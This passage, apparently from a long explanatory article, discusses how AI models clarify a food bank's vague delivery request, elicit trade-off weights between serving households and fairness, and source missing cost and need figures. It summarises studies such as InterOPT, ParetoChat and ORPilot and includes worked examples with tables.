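| Conversational assistant | 48.9% | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| GATE-style questions | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| ORPilot-style interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
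| **Multiple-choice questions** | | | |
| Three options only | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Three options and a free correction | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| The same, with a separate reviewer | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| The same, with InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT had the best result in the comparison, but it asked about four times as many questions as the same model without it. With open questions, it came third, behind an interview that needed about as many questions.

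Ge and colleagues also ran InterOPT with one stage removed. With multiple-choice questions, the ledger alone recovered every core fact in 61.5 per cent of runs and took 4.9 questions. The ledger added 10.9 percentage points and about two and a half questions. The second stage added another 6.0 points but about five more questions, so a busy manager might prefer the ledger alone. With open questions, adding the second stage cut the number of questions from 9.5 to 4.8 and raised the score from 50.6 to 53.8 per cent. The second stage alone scored 46.0 per cent, slightly below the model with no added method.

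### Open questions or a choice of answers

An open question lets the manager say something the assistant hadn't thought of. A question with options is quicker to answer and easier to turn into a constraint, but the right answer may not be among the options. For example, the assistant might offer three meanings of "fairly": every household counts equally, each area gets the same share of its need, or each area gets at least half of its need. None of these matches what a manager wants if they mean that no household should go two weeks without a parcel.

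Ge and colleagues include a fourth option, "D", which lets the user write a short correction when none of the first three fits. In a sample of 1,129 answers, none of the three fitted 132 times, or about 12 per cent, and the simulated user chose D every time. Without D, it had to pick the closest of the three, which could give the model false information. The version with D scored 50.6 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent without it, and asked no more questions. But the two versions asked different questions, so D may not account for the whole difference.

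Real people may use such an option less reliably. Some will pick a roughly right answer because writing a correction takes effort. Others may accept the assistant's framing without noticing that something is missing, like the students whose lists became narrower after they saw sample objectives.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro with no added method, options with a free correction did slightly better than open questions (50.6 against 47.2 per cent) and needed fewer questions. In work by Kobalczyk and colleagues, a model writing code could either propose a test case and ask whether it was correct, or give an input and ask what the program should return. They report that the second kind, an open question, can be more informative, though they expect it to be harder for a person to answer.

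For the food bank, it makes sense to begin with "What would make this week's deliveries fair?" and offer options only if the answer is still vague. The options should describe results the manager can picture, since "Should area B get 40 parcels or 111?" is easier to answer than a question about proportional fairness.

Questions have to be specific, whatever their format. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless rewarded for reducing uncertainty. Tying each question to a ledger entry is one way to prevent this.

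### Knowing when to stop

Stopping too early was the main weakness of InterOPT with open questions. The model declared itself ready in 98.8 per cent of runs, but an audit judged that it had stopped too early in 203 of the 500 (40.6 per cent). The ledger didn't prevent this, because the model is allowed to declare itself ready while gaps are still open. An empty ledger doesn't prove readiness either, since the model may have overlooked a gap. Entries are also marked "asked" once the question has been put, even if the answer was vague.

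Under a stricter rule, the assistant would close a gap only when the person has given a usable answer, every plausible answer leads to the same plan, or the assistant has told the person what it will assume. Ge and colleagues didn't test such a rule. It would keep recorded gaps from being dropped, but it wouldn't catch any that were never entered in the ledger.

Another option is to give the decision to a separate reviewer. In Ge and colleagues' test with open questions, the reviewer reduced silent assumptions from 0.68 to 0.42 per run, but raised the main score by only about two percentage points and added more than two questions. With multiple-choice questions, it made little difference to either. The reviewer has no access to the hidden facts, and if it runs on the same language model, it may miss the same gaps. It may help more by getting the model to flag what is unsettled, which avoids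 a silent assumption even if the answer stays unknown.

More reasoning effort doesn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini in an ordinary prompted setup, it asked very few questions at any setting above low. They think the model spent the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether it needed more information.

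Asking too many questions also causes problems. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research on programmers, who took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. The disruption depends on when a question arrives, so five questions in one conversation before work begins may be less of a burden than two that arrive hours apart. In the first quarter of the conversation, clients in the freelance jobs behind SWE-Clar revealed on average 69 per cent of the requirements missing from their initial request, so early questions can cover a lot.

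But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which programmers who use AI agents wanted the agents to pause and check with them at specific points. Of those surveyed, 65 per cent said that one reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The assistant can reduce the burden on the user by sending independent questions together, such as whether money carries over and whether one van can serve both areas. It should hold back any question that depends on an earlier answer.

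Questions also change how people treat the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw one straight away. Each participant judged three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended lock could be installed without help, as the participant wanted, but would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

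| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and few found answering a burden. But they were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation, especially if the fault lay in a part they had been asked about (60 per cent accepted it, against 43 per cent when the fault lay in another part). The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a recommendation that matched the answers. The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike a manager with $2,000 to spend.

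Even so, an assistant should be careful after a good conversation. A manager who has just explained what "fairly" means may see that the new plan reflects the explanation but not check whether it still obeys the other rules for area B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system itself should check those parts of its answer more thoroughly.

### When to state an assumption instead

The assistant doesn't have to ask about every gap. It can choose a default and state it, for example, "I have assumed that each household gets at most one parcel a week." Unlike a silent assumption, a stated one gives the manager a chance to object.

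Nguyen-Hien and colleagues studied a version of this choice by comparing tests in which the assistant's first answer was final with tests in which the simulated user could correct it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, the value-of-information method asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, because it calculated that answering first and accepting a correction was often as good as asking. Its total number of questions and corrections also fell, while the total rose for all the other methods.

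A small calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that the default is wrong, d the probability that the person notices, L the loss if nobody notices, and k the cost of a correction. The expected cost of declaring the default is

p × [(1 − d) × L + d × k],

and the assistant should ask if this is greater than the cost of a question.

Suppose the assistant declares that "fairly" means equal shares and delivers 222 and 111 parcels. This has a one in two chance of being wrong, in which case the loss would be 107 households. If the manager would notice a wrong default four times in ten and corrections involve no loss, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 107, or about 32 households, so the assistant should ask. If the manager would notice 95 times in 100, the expected loss falls to about three households. For a default with the same possible loss but only a 1 per cent chance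 of being wrong, it is less than one household even if the manager would notice only four times in ten.

So a default is suitable when a gap has one very likely answer, or when the possible answers barely affect the plan. It can also work when the answer is less certain, if the person is sure to see the assumption and can still change it. But the person may not read closely. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants named the planted fault in only 30 to 38 per cent of the faulty recommendations, although the requirements were on the screen beside them. A clearly labelled assumption should be easier to spot than a planted fault, unless it is far down a long list.

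The assistant should also settle doubtful defaults before anyone acts on the plan, even if it leaves them open while it prepares a first draft. Until the van leaves, the manager can make a correction in one sentence and the solver can rerun in a fraction of a second, but after the deliveries a correction may be impossible.

When the assistant declares an assumption, it also helps to explain what would change if the assumption were wrong. If the assistant says only "I have assumed that unspent money does not carry over," the manager has to judge a technical point without knowing why it matters. The assistant could add, "If it does, and next week's budget is only $1,200, saving $400 now would let you serve 60 more households over the two weeks."

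## Setting priorities between objectives

Suppose the manager has answered the assistant's questions, and two goals remain, to serve as many households as possible and to keep either area from falling too far behind. The assistant now knows what to measure, but not how much of one goal the manager would give up for the other. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) points out that clarifying a problem and eliciting the trade-offs within it are related but different tasks. An assistant can clarify the problem perfectly and still return a plan the manager doesn't want.

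### What fairness costs

Let T be the number of households served and p the percentage of need met in the worse-served area. To meet p per cent of the need in area B, the food bank sends 2p parcels there, which costs 20p dollars. The rest of the $2,000 buys 500 − 5p parcels in area A. Adding the two gives

T = 500 − 3p.

The formula holds from p = 20, where everyone in A gets a parcel, to p ≈ 55.6, where both areas get the same share. Below 20, the food bank would have money left that it could not spend in A. Above 55.6, A would become the worse-served area. The plans between these two values form the Pareto frontier, where neither goal can improve without worsening the other.

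| Parcels in A | Parcels in B | Households served (T) | Need met in the worse-served area (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 440 | 20% |
| 325 | 70 | 395 | 35% |
| 250 | 100 | 350 | 50% |
| 222 | 111 | 333 | 55.5% |

Fairness therefore has a fixed price here. Each extra percentage point for the worse-served area costs three households.

### Why "how important?" is a bad question

Asking a manager to rate the importance of each goal out of 100 can lead to a plan that conflicts with their priorities. Suppose the manager says 30 for households and 70 for fairness, and the assistant tells the solver to maximise 0.3T + 0.7p. The plan with 400 and 40 parcels scores 146, and the plan with 222 and 111 scores about 139. The solver therefore returns the first plan, which is the least fair on the frontier, even though the manager gave fairness most of the weight.

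The units cause this. In this score a household counts for 0.3 and a percentage point for 0.7, so a point is worth 2.3 households, but gaining a point means giving up three households. The manager would have had to give fairness a weight above 75 to get a different plan. If the assistant had written fairness as a fraction, from 0.2 to 0.555, even a weight of 99 would have been too low.

Rescaling removes this problem. The assistant converts each goal to a scale that runs from 0 at its worst value on the frontier to 1 at its best:

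T′ = (T − 333)/107 and p′ = (p − 20)/35.5.

With the same weights, the first plan now scores 0.3 and the last 0.7, so the solver returns 222 and 111. A percentage point is now worth about seven households.

But the manager never said whether a point was worth seven households or 2.3. The question about importance didn't mention any amounts, so the manager's answer fits either figure. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), a job-seeker's most important goal is a high salary, yet she wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. Morton and Fasolo, who both work in decision analysis, say in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) that they regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them.

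### Asking about amounts

To get swing weights, the assistant asks a question that states the ranges. It could say, "Imagine a plan that serves 333 households and meets 20 per cent of the need in one area. You can improve one of these, either to 440 households or to 55.5 per cent. Which would you choose?" If the manager chooses the fairness improvement, it gets 100 points, and the assistant asks how many points the other deserves. An answer of 43 gives weights of 100/143 and 43/143, or about 0.7 and 0.3. These are the same weights as before, but they now refer to amounts the manager has considered.

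The assistant can also ask about the trade-off directly: "Would you serve three fewer households to raise the worst-served area by one percentage point?" Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for a loss on another. The number three comes from the frontier, so the answer shows which plan the manager prefers. A manager who would always say yes should get the plan with 222 and 111, and one who would always say no should get the plan with 400 and 40.

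The manager doesn't have to know the exact rate, either. "Between five and ten households a point" is enough, because the whole range lies above three. Pöyhönen describes a family of such methods, called preference programming, in which people give ranges instead of single numbers and narrow them only until one option comes out ahead.

Asking the question at more than one place on the frontier is useful, because the manager might agree to the exchange when area B has 20 per cent of what it needs and refuse it at 35 per cent. This preference is sensible, but no pair of weights can represent it.

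### Plans that no weights select

When the frontier is straight, the weighted score changes at a constant rate along it. The highest-scoring plan is therefore 222 and 111 if the rescaled weight on fairness is above 0.5, and 400 and 40 if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every plan ties (apart from rounding to whole parcels) and the solver's choice is arbitrary. A manager who wanted 325 and 70 could not reliably get it by adjusting the weights.

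Setting a limit produces this plan directly. If the assistant has the solver maximise T subject to p ≥ 35, the plan sends 70 parcels to B and spends the remaining $1,300 on 325 parcels in A.

When the frontier bends inward, the plans in the middle cannot even tie for the best weighted score. Suppose the van driver can follow only three routes, which serve 440, 380 and 333 households and meet 20, 35 and 55.5 per cent of the need in the worse-served area. The middle route is on the frontier because neither of the others beats it on both goals. With each goal rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it scores 0.44 on households and 0.42 on fairness, so its weighted average cannot exceed 0.44. Each of the other routes scores 1 on one goal and 0 on the other, so one of them always averages at least 0.5, because at least one of the two weights is that large. The solver will therefore never return the middle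 route, whatever the weights. It will return that route if it maximises households served while meeting at least 35 per cent of the need in the worse-served area.

Ceyhan calls such plans "unsupported" and notes that weighted sums can miss them when the choices are discrete. Many business decisions are discrete, such as which vans to hire or which depots to open. Weights work better on a frontier that bulges outward, where different weights can lead to different plans along the curve.

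### Four ways to state a priority

The assistant has at least four ways to pass the manager's priorities to the solver, and each one needs a different question.

| Method | What the solver does | Question for the manager | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with swing weights | Maximises w₁T′ + w₂p′ | "Which of these two improvements is worth more, and by how much?" | A gain on one goal makes up for a loss on the other at a steady rate |
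| Strict ranking | Maximises T, then maximises p among the plans with the highest T | "Would you accept any loss of fairness to serve one more household?" | One goal really does come first, as safety sometimes does |
| Limits on all goals but one | Maximises T subject to p ≥ L | "What is the least that either area should get?" | The manager can name a minimum and defend it |
| Targets with penalties | Minimises a × (shortfall in T) + b × (shortfall in p) | "What result would satisfy you on each goal, and how bad is it to miss?" | The manager thinks in satisfactory levels, which may be out of reach together |

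Under a strict ranking, the second goal matters only when plans tie on the first. If households come first, the solver returns 400 parcels in A and 40 in B, and fairness has no influence because no other plan serves 440 households. In the earlier case, where parcels cost $4 in both areas and many plans tied at 500 households, the fairness goal would lead to 333 parcels in A and 167 in B. A softer ranking allows a small loss on the first goal to improve the second. If the manager accepts a loss of up to 5 per cent of the households, the plan becomes 365 parcels in A and 54 in B.

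Limits are easy to understand, but people may set them without knowing how much they give up on other objectives. The assistant should state this trade-off beside the limit: "At 35 per cent, each further point means three fewer households." It should also give the highest possible value, because no feasible plan could meet a limit of 60 per cent.

Targets can produce the same jumps as weights. Suppose the manager would be satisfied with 420 households in total and 45 per cent in the worse-served area. The food bank can't reach both, since reaching 45 per cent limits the total to 365 households, and serving 420 households leaves the worse-served area at about 27 per cent. As with the soft rule for area B in the first section, the solver meets one target in full and misses the other. It meets the fairness target if a missing percentage point is penalised more than three times as heavily as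 a missing household, and the household target if it is penalised less than that.

To get a compromise, the solver can instead minimise the larger of the two shortfalls, with each measured as a fraction of its goal's range. It then returns 320 parcels in A and 72 in B, which serves 392 households and gives B 36 per cent of its need. Both goals miss their targets by about a quarter of their range. Ceyhan describes a general form of this method, which dates from 1982:

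maximise φ + ρ Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ), subject to wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ φ for every goal i.

Here zᵢ is the result on goal i, rᵢ is its target, and φ is the smallest weighted surplus, which is negative when the plan misses a target. The term with the small number ρ stops the solver from choosing a plan when another is better on one goal and no worse on the others. With suitable targets, this method can find every plan on the frontier, including the middle route that no choice of weights could produce.

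For the food bank, a limit is probably the best choice. The manager can picture 70 parcels arriving in area B, and can reach any plan on the frontier by moving the limit. With six or seven goals, choosing a limit for all but one would be much harder, and targets might work better.

### How far people adjust their weights

Swing weights are correct only for the ranges in the question, so they have to change when the ranges do. Suppose the food bank adopts the earlier idea of a collection point in B, at $5 a parcel. The plan that serves the most households then reaches 400 in A and 80 in B, and the equal-share plan reaches 307 and 154. The range for households shrinks from 107 to 19, but the range for fairness is nearly as wide as before, from 40 to about 77 per cent.

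If a manager gave households a weight of 0.7 and fairness a weight of 0.3 in the original problem, one percentage point of fairness counted as much as 1.3 households. To keep that rate, the weight on households should now fall to 0.29. If the assistant reuses 0.7, the solver returns 400 households and 80% fairness, even though the manager would give up 1.3 households for another point of fairness and gaining one now requires giving up only half a household.

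Psychologists have tested whether people make this correction themselves. Fischer compared three ways of asking for weights in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), using a task that Baron describes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000). Participants weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days, which ranged either from 10 to 20 or from 5 to 25. Doubling the range of vacation days should double their weight relative to salary, but the weight did not increase when participants simply rated importance.

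The usual measure is an index that equals 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them. Monat (2009) collects the published values in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Fischer's values were 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Von Nitzsch and Weber, who introduced the index in 1993, found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The adjustment was smaller than the theory requires for both methods tested in their study, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*.

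So people barely adjust when asked about importance, and adjust incompletely when asked about amounts. Whether this matters depends on the case. At the food bank, a manager who moved a third of the way from 0.7 to 0.29 would stop at 0.56, and the solver would still return 400 and 80. One who moved 62 per cent of the way would stop at 0.44 and get the right plan.

Monat gives an example in which 62 per cent is not enough. A buyer who cares mainly about price compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive is clearly the best in every other respect. If the $200 difference is stretched over a full scale from 0 to 10 and price has a weight of 0.7, the cheapest car wins. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win easily. With the adjustment that Fischer measured for swing weights, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the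 cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat built the example to expose the fault by putting a heavy weight on a goal where the options hardly differ, and he accepts that in many cases the error doesn't change the choice.

His remedy is to run the scale for each goal from the worst to the best value the person can reasonably imagine, rather than the worst to the best on offer, and to keep the weights the same from one decision to the next. This suits people who have a stable sense of what matters to them, but the weights will be wrong if they choose the endpoints badly. A simpler option for a formalising assistant is to store the exchange rate, such as 1.3 households per point, and recompute the weights whenever the ranges change.

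### Other distortions in the answers

People can also answer trade-off questions inconsistently. Baron asked 53 people how much extra travel they would accept to buy a CD player or a television at a lower price, or how much more they would pay for a shorter trip. The television's prices were three times the CD player's. The answers implied that an hour was worth $16 to $40 to someone buying the CD player and $29 to $76 to someone buying the television. An hour of travel is the same in both cases, but people seem to judge a saving as a proportion of the price. Likewise, "three fewer households out of 440" might sound like a smaller loss to the manager than "three fewer households".

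The number a method starts from also affects the result. Pöyhönen found that people tend to move up or down from that number in even steps. In a method that gives the least important goal 10 points, someone might rate four goals 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, which gives the most important improvement 100, the same person might rate them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the top goal gets half the total weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second.

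The wording of the list also matters because, as Morton and Fasolo report, splitting a goal into parts tends to raise its total weight. If the manager's list contains both "an equal share for each area" and "no area feels forgotten", fairness may count for more than the manager intends. Pöyhönen adds that this pattern comes from group averages, and that splitting a goal can also lower its weight for an individual.

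The best defence is to ask for the same judgement in two ways and show the person any conflict. If the manager would give up three households for one point but refuses to give up 30 for ten, one of the answers may be a mistake, or extra fairness may really be worth less to the manager as area B gets more, and only the manager can say which. Baron reports that participants in an earlier study of health judgements had no serious objections to resolving such inconsistencies, and that different ways of measuring their values then agreed more often. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) found that people who understand the method and its biases are less prone to those biases, although Pöyhönen had earlier called the evidence from these small groups very preliminary.

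### Comparing goals in pairs

Some methods have the person compare goals two at a time instead of asking for weights. The best known is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The person says which goal in each pair matters more and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme), and the method calculates weights from the answers. "Strongly more important" counts as 5, so if there are only two goals and a manager rates fairness strongly more important than the other, fairness gets 5/6 of the weight.

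AHP is simple to use, and people have used it to make strategic energy decisions and select research projects, among other things. It also measures how consistent a person's answers are. If someone says that cost matters twice as much as speed and speed three times as much as comfort, then cost should matter six times as much as comfort. But this check can't show whether the person had the right amounts in mind. It also needs at least three goals, so it wouldn't work for the food bank, which has only two.

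The more basic objection is that the standard AHP question, like the question about importance out of 100, leaves out the ranges. Pöyhönen and her colleagues tried adding them and saw no clear difference, which she attributes partly to the design of the experiment. Equal steps on the AHP scale also change the weights by unequal amounts. With two goals, moving from 1 to 2 raises the larger weight from 50 to 67 per cent, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 89 to 90.

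The words are another source of error. Pöyhönen compared the usual scale, on which "strongly more important" stands for 5, with one on which it stands for 2.33. People chose the phrase about as often on both scales, in 22 and 18 per cent of their answers, although with two goals it gives the more important one a weight of 83 per cent on the usual scale and 70 per cent on the other. They apparently responded to the words and paid little attention to the numbers.

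Even so, Pöyhönen concludes that all the weighting methods she studied are equally acceptable in practice, provided that a skilled analyst guides the person and checks the answers for consistency. She adds that an analyst can combine the methods' best features, for example by adding ranges to the AHP questions. This is a reasonable defence of pairwise comparison, but it depends on the analyst, so a formalising assistant that conducts the interview has to do the analyst's work itself.

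### Setting priorities in conversation

ParetoChat, which Ceyhan developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, lets people state priorities in ordinary language. A language model receives the user's request, a description of each goal, and a list of the methods the solver supports. It translates the request into weights, a ranking, limits or targets, without changing the rules of the problem. The solver then finds a plan, and the system presents the results and explains how it translated the request. The user can save the plan, reject it or ask for another.

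In a sample conversation, the user first asks for a balance between cost and delivery time. ParetoChat gives them equal weights and finds a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes. The user then asks for something around 30 minutes. ParetoChat treats this as a target and finds a plan that costs €25,000 and takes 34 minutes. The user finds this too expensive and asks for something in between. ParetoChat searches only between the two plans, again with equal weights, and finds one that costs €14,000 and takes 35 minutes.

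This way of handling "in between" could fail at the food bank. With equal weights, every plan on the straight frontier ties after rescaling, and without rescaling the solver returns 400 and 40 again. ParetoChat tries up to three variations when the solver repeats an earlier plan, but setting a limit halfway between the two plans would be more reliable.

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a simulated user, a language model that could request plans and see a score for each one. Neither had access to the formula behind the scores. The comparison included two older interactive methods. In the reference-point method, the user sets a target for every goal. In NIMBUS, the user looks at a plan and says which goals should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. The test problems involved choosing items for a knapsack of limited capacity or dividing a set of elements into groups.

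The table gives averages over 30 runs in which the hidden formula was a weighted sum. The gap is the difference in score between the user's final choice and the best available plan, expressed as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst plans on the frontier.

| Problem | ParetoChat | Reference-point method | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, two goals | 5.3 plans reviewed, gap 0.8% | 13.3 plans, 2.8% | 14.0 plans, 1.0% |
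| Knapsack, three goals | 6.1 plans, 4.2% | 18.1 plans, 1.6% | 17.8 plans, 6.4% |
| Knapsack, four goals | 5.6 plans, 6.5% | 19.5 plans, 1.6% | 14.8 plans, 6.2% |
| Dividing a set, two goals | 5.6 plans, 0.4% | 9.5 plans, 0.4% | 10.5 plans, 0.3% |

ParetoChat's users reviewed far fewer plans, partly because it presents one at a time while the other methods can present several. They still found good plans when there were two goals, but with three or four the reference-point method found clearly better ones. When the hidden formula was curved, so that improvements mattered less as a goal approached its best value, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every type of problem. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to try at least 15 rounds, the gap with three goals fell from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent, and the user reviewed about 11 plans instead of six. A busy manager might not be willing to go through that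 many rounds.

These results may overstate the system's performance, because Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the user and ParetoChat, and a model may interpret its own phrasing easily. The goals in each test problem were also on similar scales, so the tests could not reveal the unit mistake that led the food bank to 400 and 40.

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from the company's courier assignments, where the solver accepted only weights and rankings. In one case, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the least delivery delay. ParetoChat gave that goal a weight of 0.8 and found a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked how low the delay could go and got the same plan. When the user repeated the question, ParetoChat raised the weight to 0.9 and the delay fell to 285 minutes. ParetoChat put delivery delay strictly first only after the user asked for the "lexicographic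 method", a technical term for strict ranking that few managers would know. Ranking it first didn't reduce the delay further.

Ceyhan concludes that the system must show its weights and other settings so that users can correct them. This would have helped the courier user but not the food bank's manager, who gave fairness a weight of 70 per cent and would see the same figure on the screen. The assistant should also state the exchange rate, for example, "This plan treats one percentage point as worth 2.3 households," so that the manager can disagree with it.

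Correcting priorities can't make up for a missing goal. Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat assumes its list of goals is right, has no systematic way to detect others, and can't yet handle groups. If the manager rejects every plan from 400 and 40 to 222 and 111, the assistant should stop asking about trade-offs and go back to asking what else matters.

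## Finding or estimating missing numbers

The manager's request contained only one number, the $2,000 budget. The model needs at least four more: the cost of a parcel and the number of households in need in each area. Even when the goals and priorities are clear, the assistant has to find or estimate these numbers, because a solver will still produce an answer if they are invented.

### A record of where each number came from

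The assistant can start by listing every number the model needs and marking each one as stated by the person, retrieved from a record or published source, calculated from other numbers, or, if none of these apply, guessed. For each guess, the assistant decides whether to ask the person, search for the figure, estimate it, or look for a plan that doesn't depend on it.

For the food bank, the record might look like this:

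| Number | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly budget | $2,000 | Stated | The manager, this morning |
| Cost of a parcel in A | $4 | Calculated | Last month's ledger: $4,800 for 1,200 parcels |
| Cost of a parcel in B | $10 | Guessed | The assistant's estimate, allowing for the longer drive |
| Households in need in A | 400 | Retrieved | This week's sign-up list |
| Households in need in B | 200 | Calculated | City survey last spring: 500 people, at 2.5 per household |
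| Parcels per household | 1 | Guessed | Usual practice |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a limit of one parcel looks like a rule rather than data. A calculated number has the same weaknesses as its inputs, so if one input is a guess, the result is too.

Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built an assistant that keeps a table of this kind. It helps small shops with inventory control, which means deciding when and how much to reorder. The table has 12 entries, such as the cost of storing an item and the time a delivery takes, each with a value, a unit and a status. After every reply from the shop's manager, the assistant fills in new information, flags contradictions and asks about whatever is still open. Duan and colleagues keep the table outside the conversation because a language model may lose earlier details in a long exchange or make up missing ones.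 In one conversation, the owner of a bike repair shop first said that customers who find an item out of stock go elsewhere, and later said that some of them wait. The assistant pointed out the conflict and asked which was right.

Their status column has only two values, "defined" and "undefined", so an answer like "maybe 3 days max", which one participant gave about how long items stay fresh, looks as reliable in the table as a figure from the accounts. Recording the source of each number as well would show which ones are worth checking.

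### What people know and what records know

People are the best source for their own rules and limits. Only the manager can say whether the $2,000 is firm or whether the driver will make a second trip. A sales ledger doesn't show whether a customer who found an empty shelf would have waited. Records are usually better than memory for costs and counts, and public data can supply distances, populations and fuel prices. But records go out of date, and the manager may know that a church started feeding 50 of the households in B last month. If the manager contradicts a record, the assistant should ask why before choosing between them.

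Records seldom contain the exact number a model needs. Xie (2026), in *ORPilot*, gives the example of a delivery model that needs the distance between every pair of locations, when the company has only their coordinates. Another model needs total demand per period, when the company has a ledger with one row per order. ORPilot is a system that handles this in three stages:

1. An interviewer asks at most one question per turn and finishes with a summary of the problem for the user to correct.
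2. A data collector tells the user which tables to prepare and checks them for gaps. If the user has coordinates but no distances, it changes its request.
3. A third component works out which numbers the tables don't contain, then writes and runs a program to calculate them.

The data stay in files, which the language model accesses only by writing code. This lets the system handle tables far too large to fit in a prompt.

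Xie tried ORPilot on three large problems with synthetic data. The largest covered a year of production and shipping for 50 factories, 50 distribution centres, 500 customers and 500 products, and its model had 9.7 million variables. The solver code ran without errors for all three. In the first interview, ORPilot wrongly assumed that production costs and storage limits changed from month to month and that the warehouses started with stock. The user corrected these mistakes after reading the summary.

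These tests hardly used the calculation stage, because Xie's tables already contained almost everything. The only number ORPilot had to calculate was a large constant linking yes-or-no choices to quantities, like the 200 in the van rule xB ≤ 200y. Xie also reports 75 per cent accuracy on IndustryOR with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the simpler NL4Opt problems, ORPilot's best score was 76.6 per cent, against 93 per cent for LLMOPT, which uses a model trained for such tasks. Both test sets consist of finished problem texts, so Xie ran ORPilot on them in a special mode, and the scores provide little evidence of how well it collects data from people.

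*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how well models get parameters from tables. It took existing test problems, moved the numbers into separate tables, and made some of the numbers harder to get. A model might have to pick the right column from several similar ones, calculate profit from revenue and expenses, or predict next month's value from at least seven earlier values. A model scored 1 if its optimal value matched the correct one, proportionally less the larger its error, and 0 if its code didn't run. The highest average score in any setting was 0.77.

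Unrelated columns did little harm, but columns with similar meanings lowered the scores. A food bank's accounts could easily contain such columns, such as the cost per parcel, the cost per trip and the cost budgeted in January. Liu and colleagues also found that predictions were often close to the true value and that poor forecasts could not explain the whole drop. Sometimes a model predicted a number correctly but failed to use it in the formulation.

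The models in that test included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest. A newer result comes from AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A company that relied on one attempt would still want to check the model's answer.

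### Checking a figure before using it

A number can be accurate and still be wrong for the model, so the assistant should check at least its unit, its date and the population it describes.

The survey of area B counted 500 people, but the model takes the number of households as input. If the assistant entered 500 anyway, the plan that serves the most households would stay at 400 and 40, so nobody would notice the mistake. The equal-share plan would move from 222 and 111 to 121 and 151, taking about 100 parcels from area A.

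The survey also dates from last spring, and it covered everyone in B who was short of food, including people who now go to the church. If the church feeds 50 of the 200 households, the equal-share plan becomes 258 and 96. The survey doesn't show how many households the church feeds, but the assistant can ask the manager, "The city counted 200 households in area B last spring. Is that still about right for the people you serve?"

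Costs need a similar check. Suppose last month's ledger shows $5,000 for 1,200 parcels in area A, or about $4.17 each, but the total includes a $200 van repair. The model should use the cost of one more parcel, which would not have caused another repair, so the right figure is $4. With $4.17, the food bank would plan 33 parcels for area B instead of 40.

### Which number is worth chasing

Sensitivity analysis can show which guesses matter. The table lists the parcels for A and then B as one number changes at a time, under three readings of the manager's request.

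| Change | Most households | Equal shares | Half of each area's need at the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400, 40 | 222, 111 | 200, 100 |
| A parcel in B costs $5, not $10 | 400, 80 | 307, 154 | 200, 100 |
| A parcel in A costs $5, not $4 | 400, 0 | 200, 100 | 200, 100 |
| 500 households in A are in need, not 400 | 500, 0 | 250, 100 | 250, 100 |
| 300 households in B are in need, not 200 | 400, 40 | 174, 130 | 200, 150 (over budget, at $2,300) |

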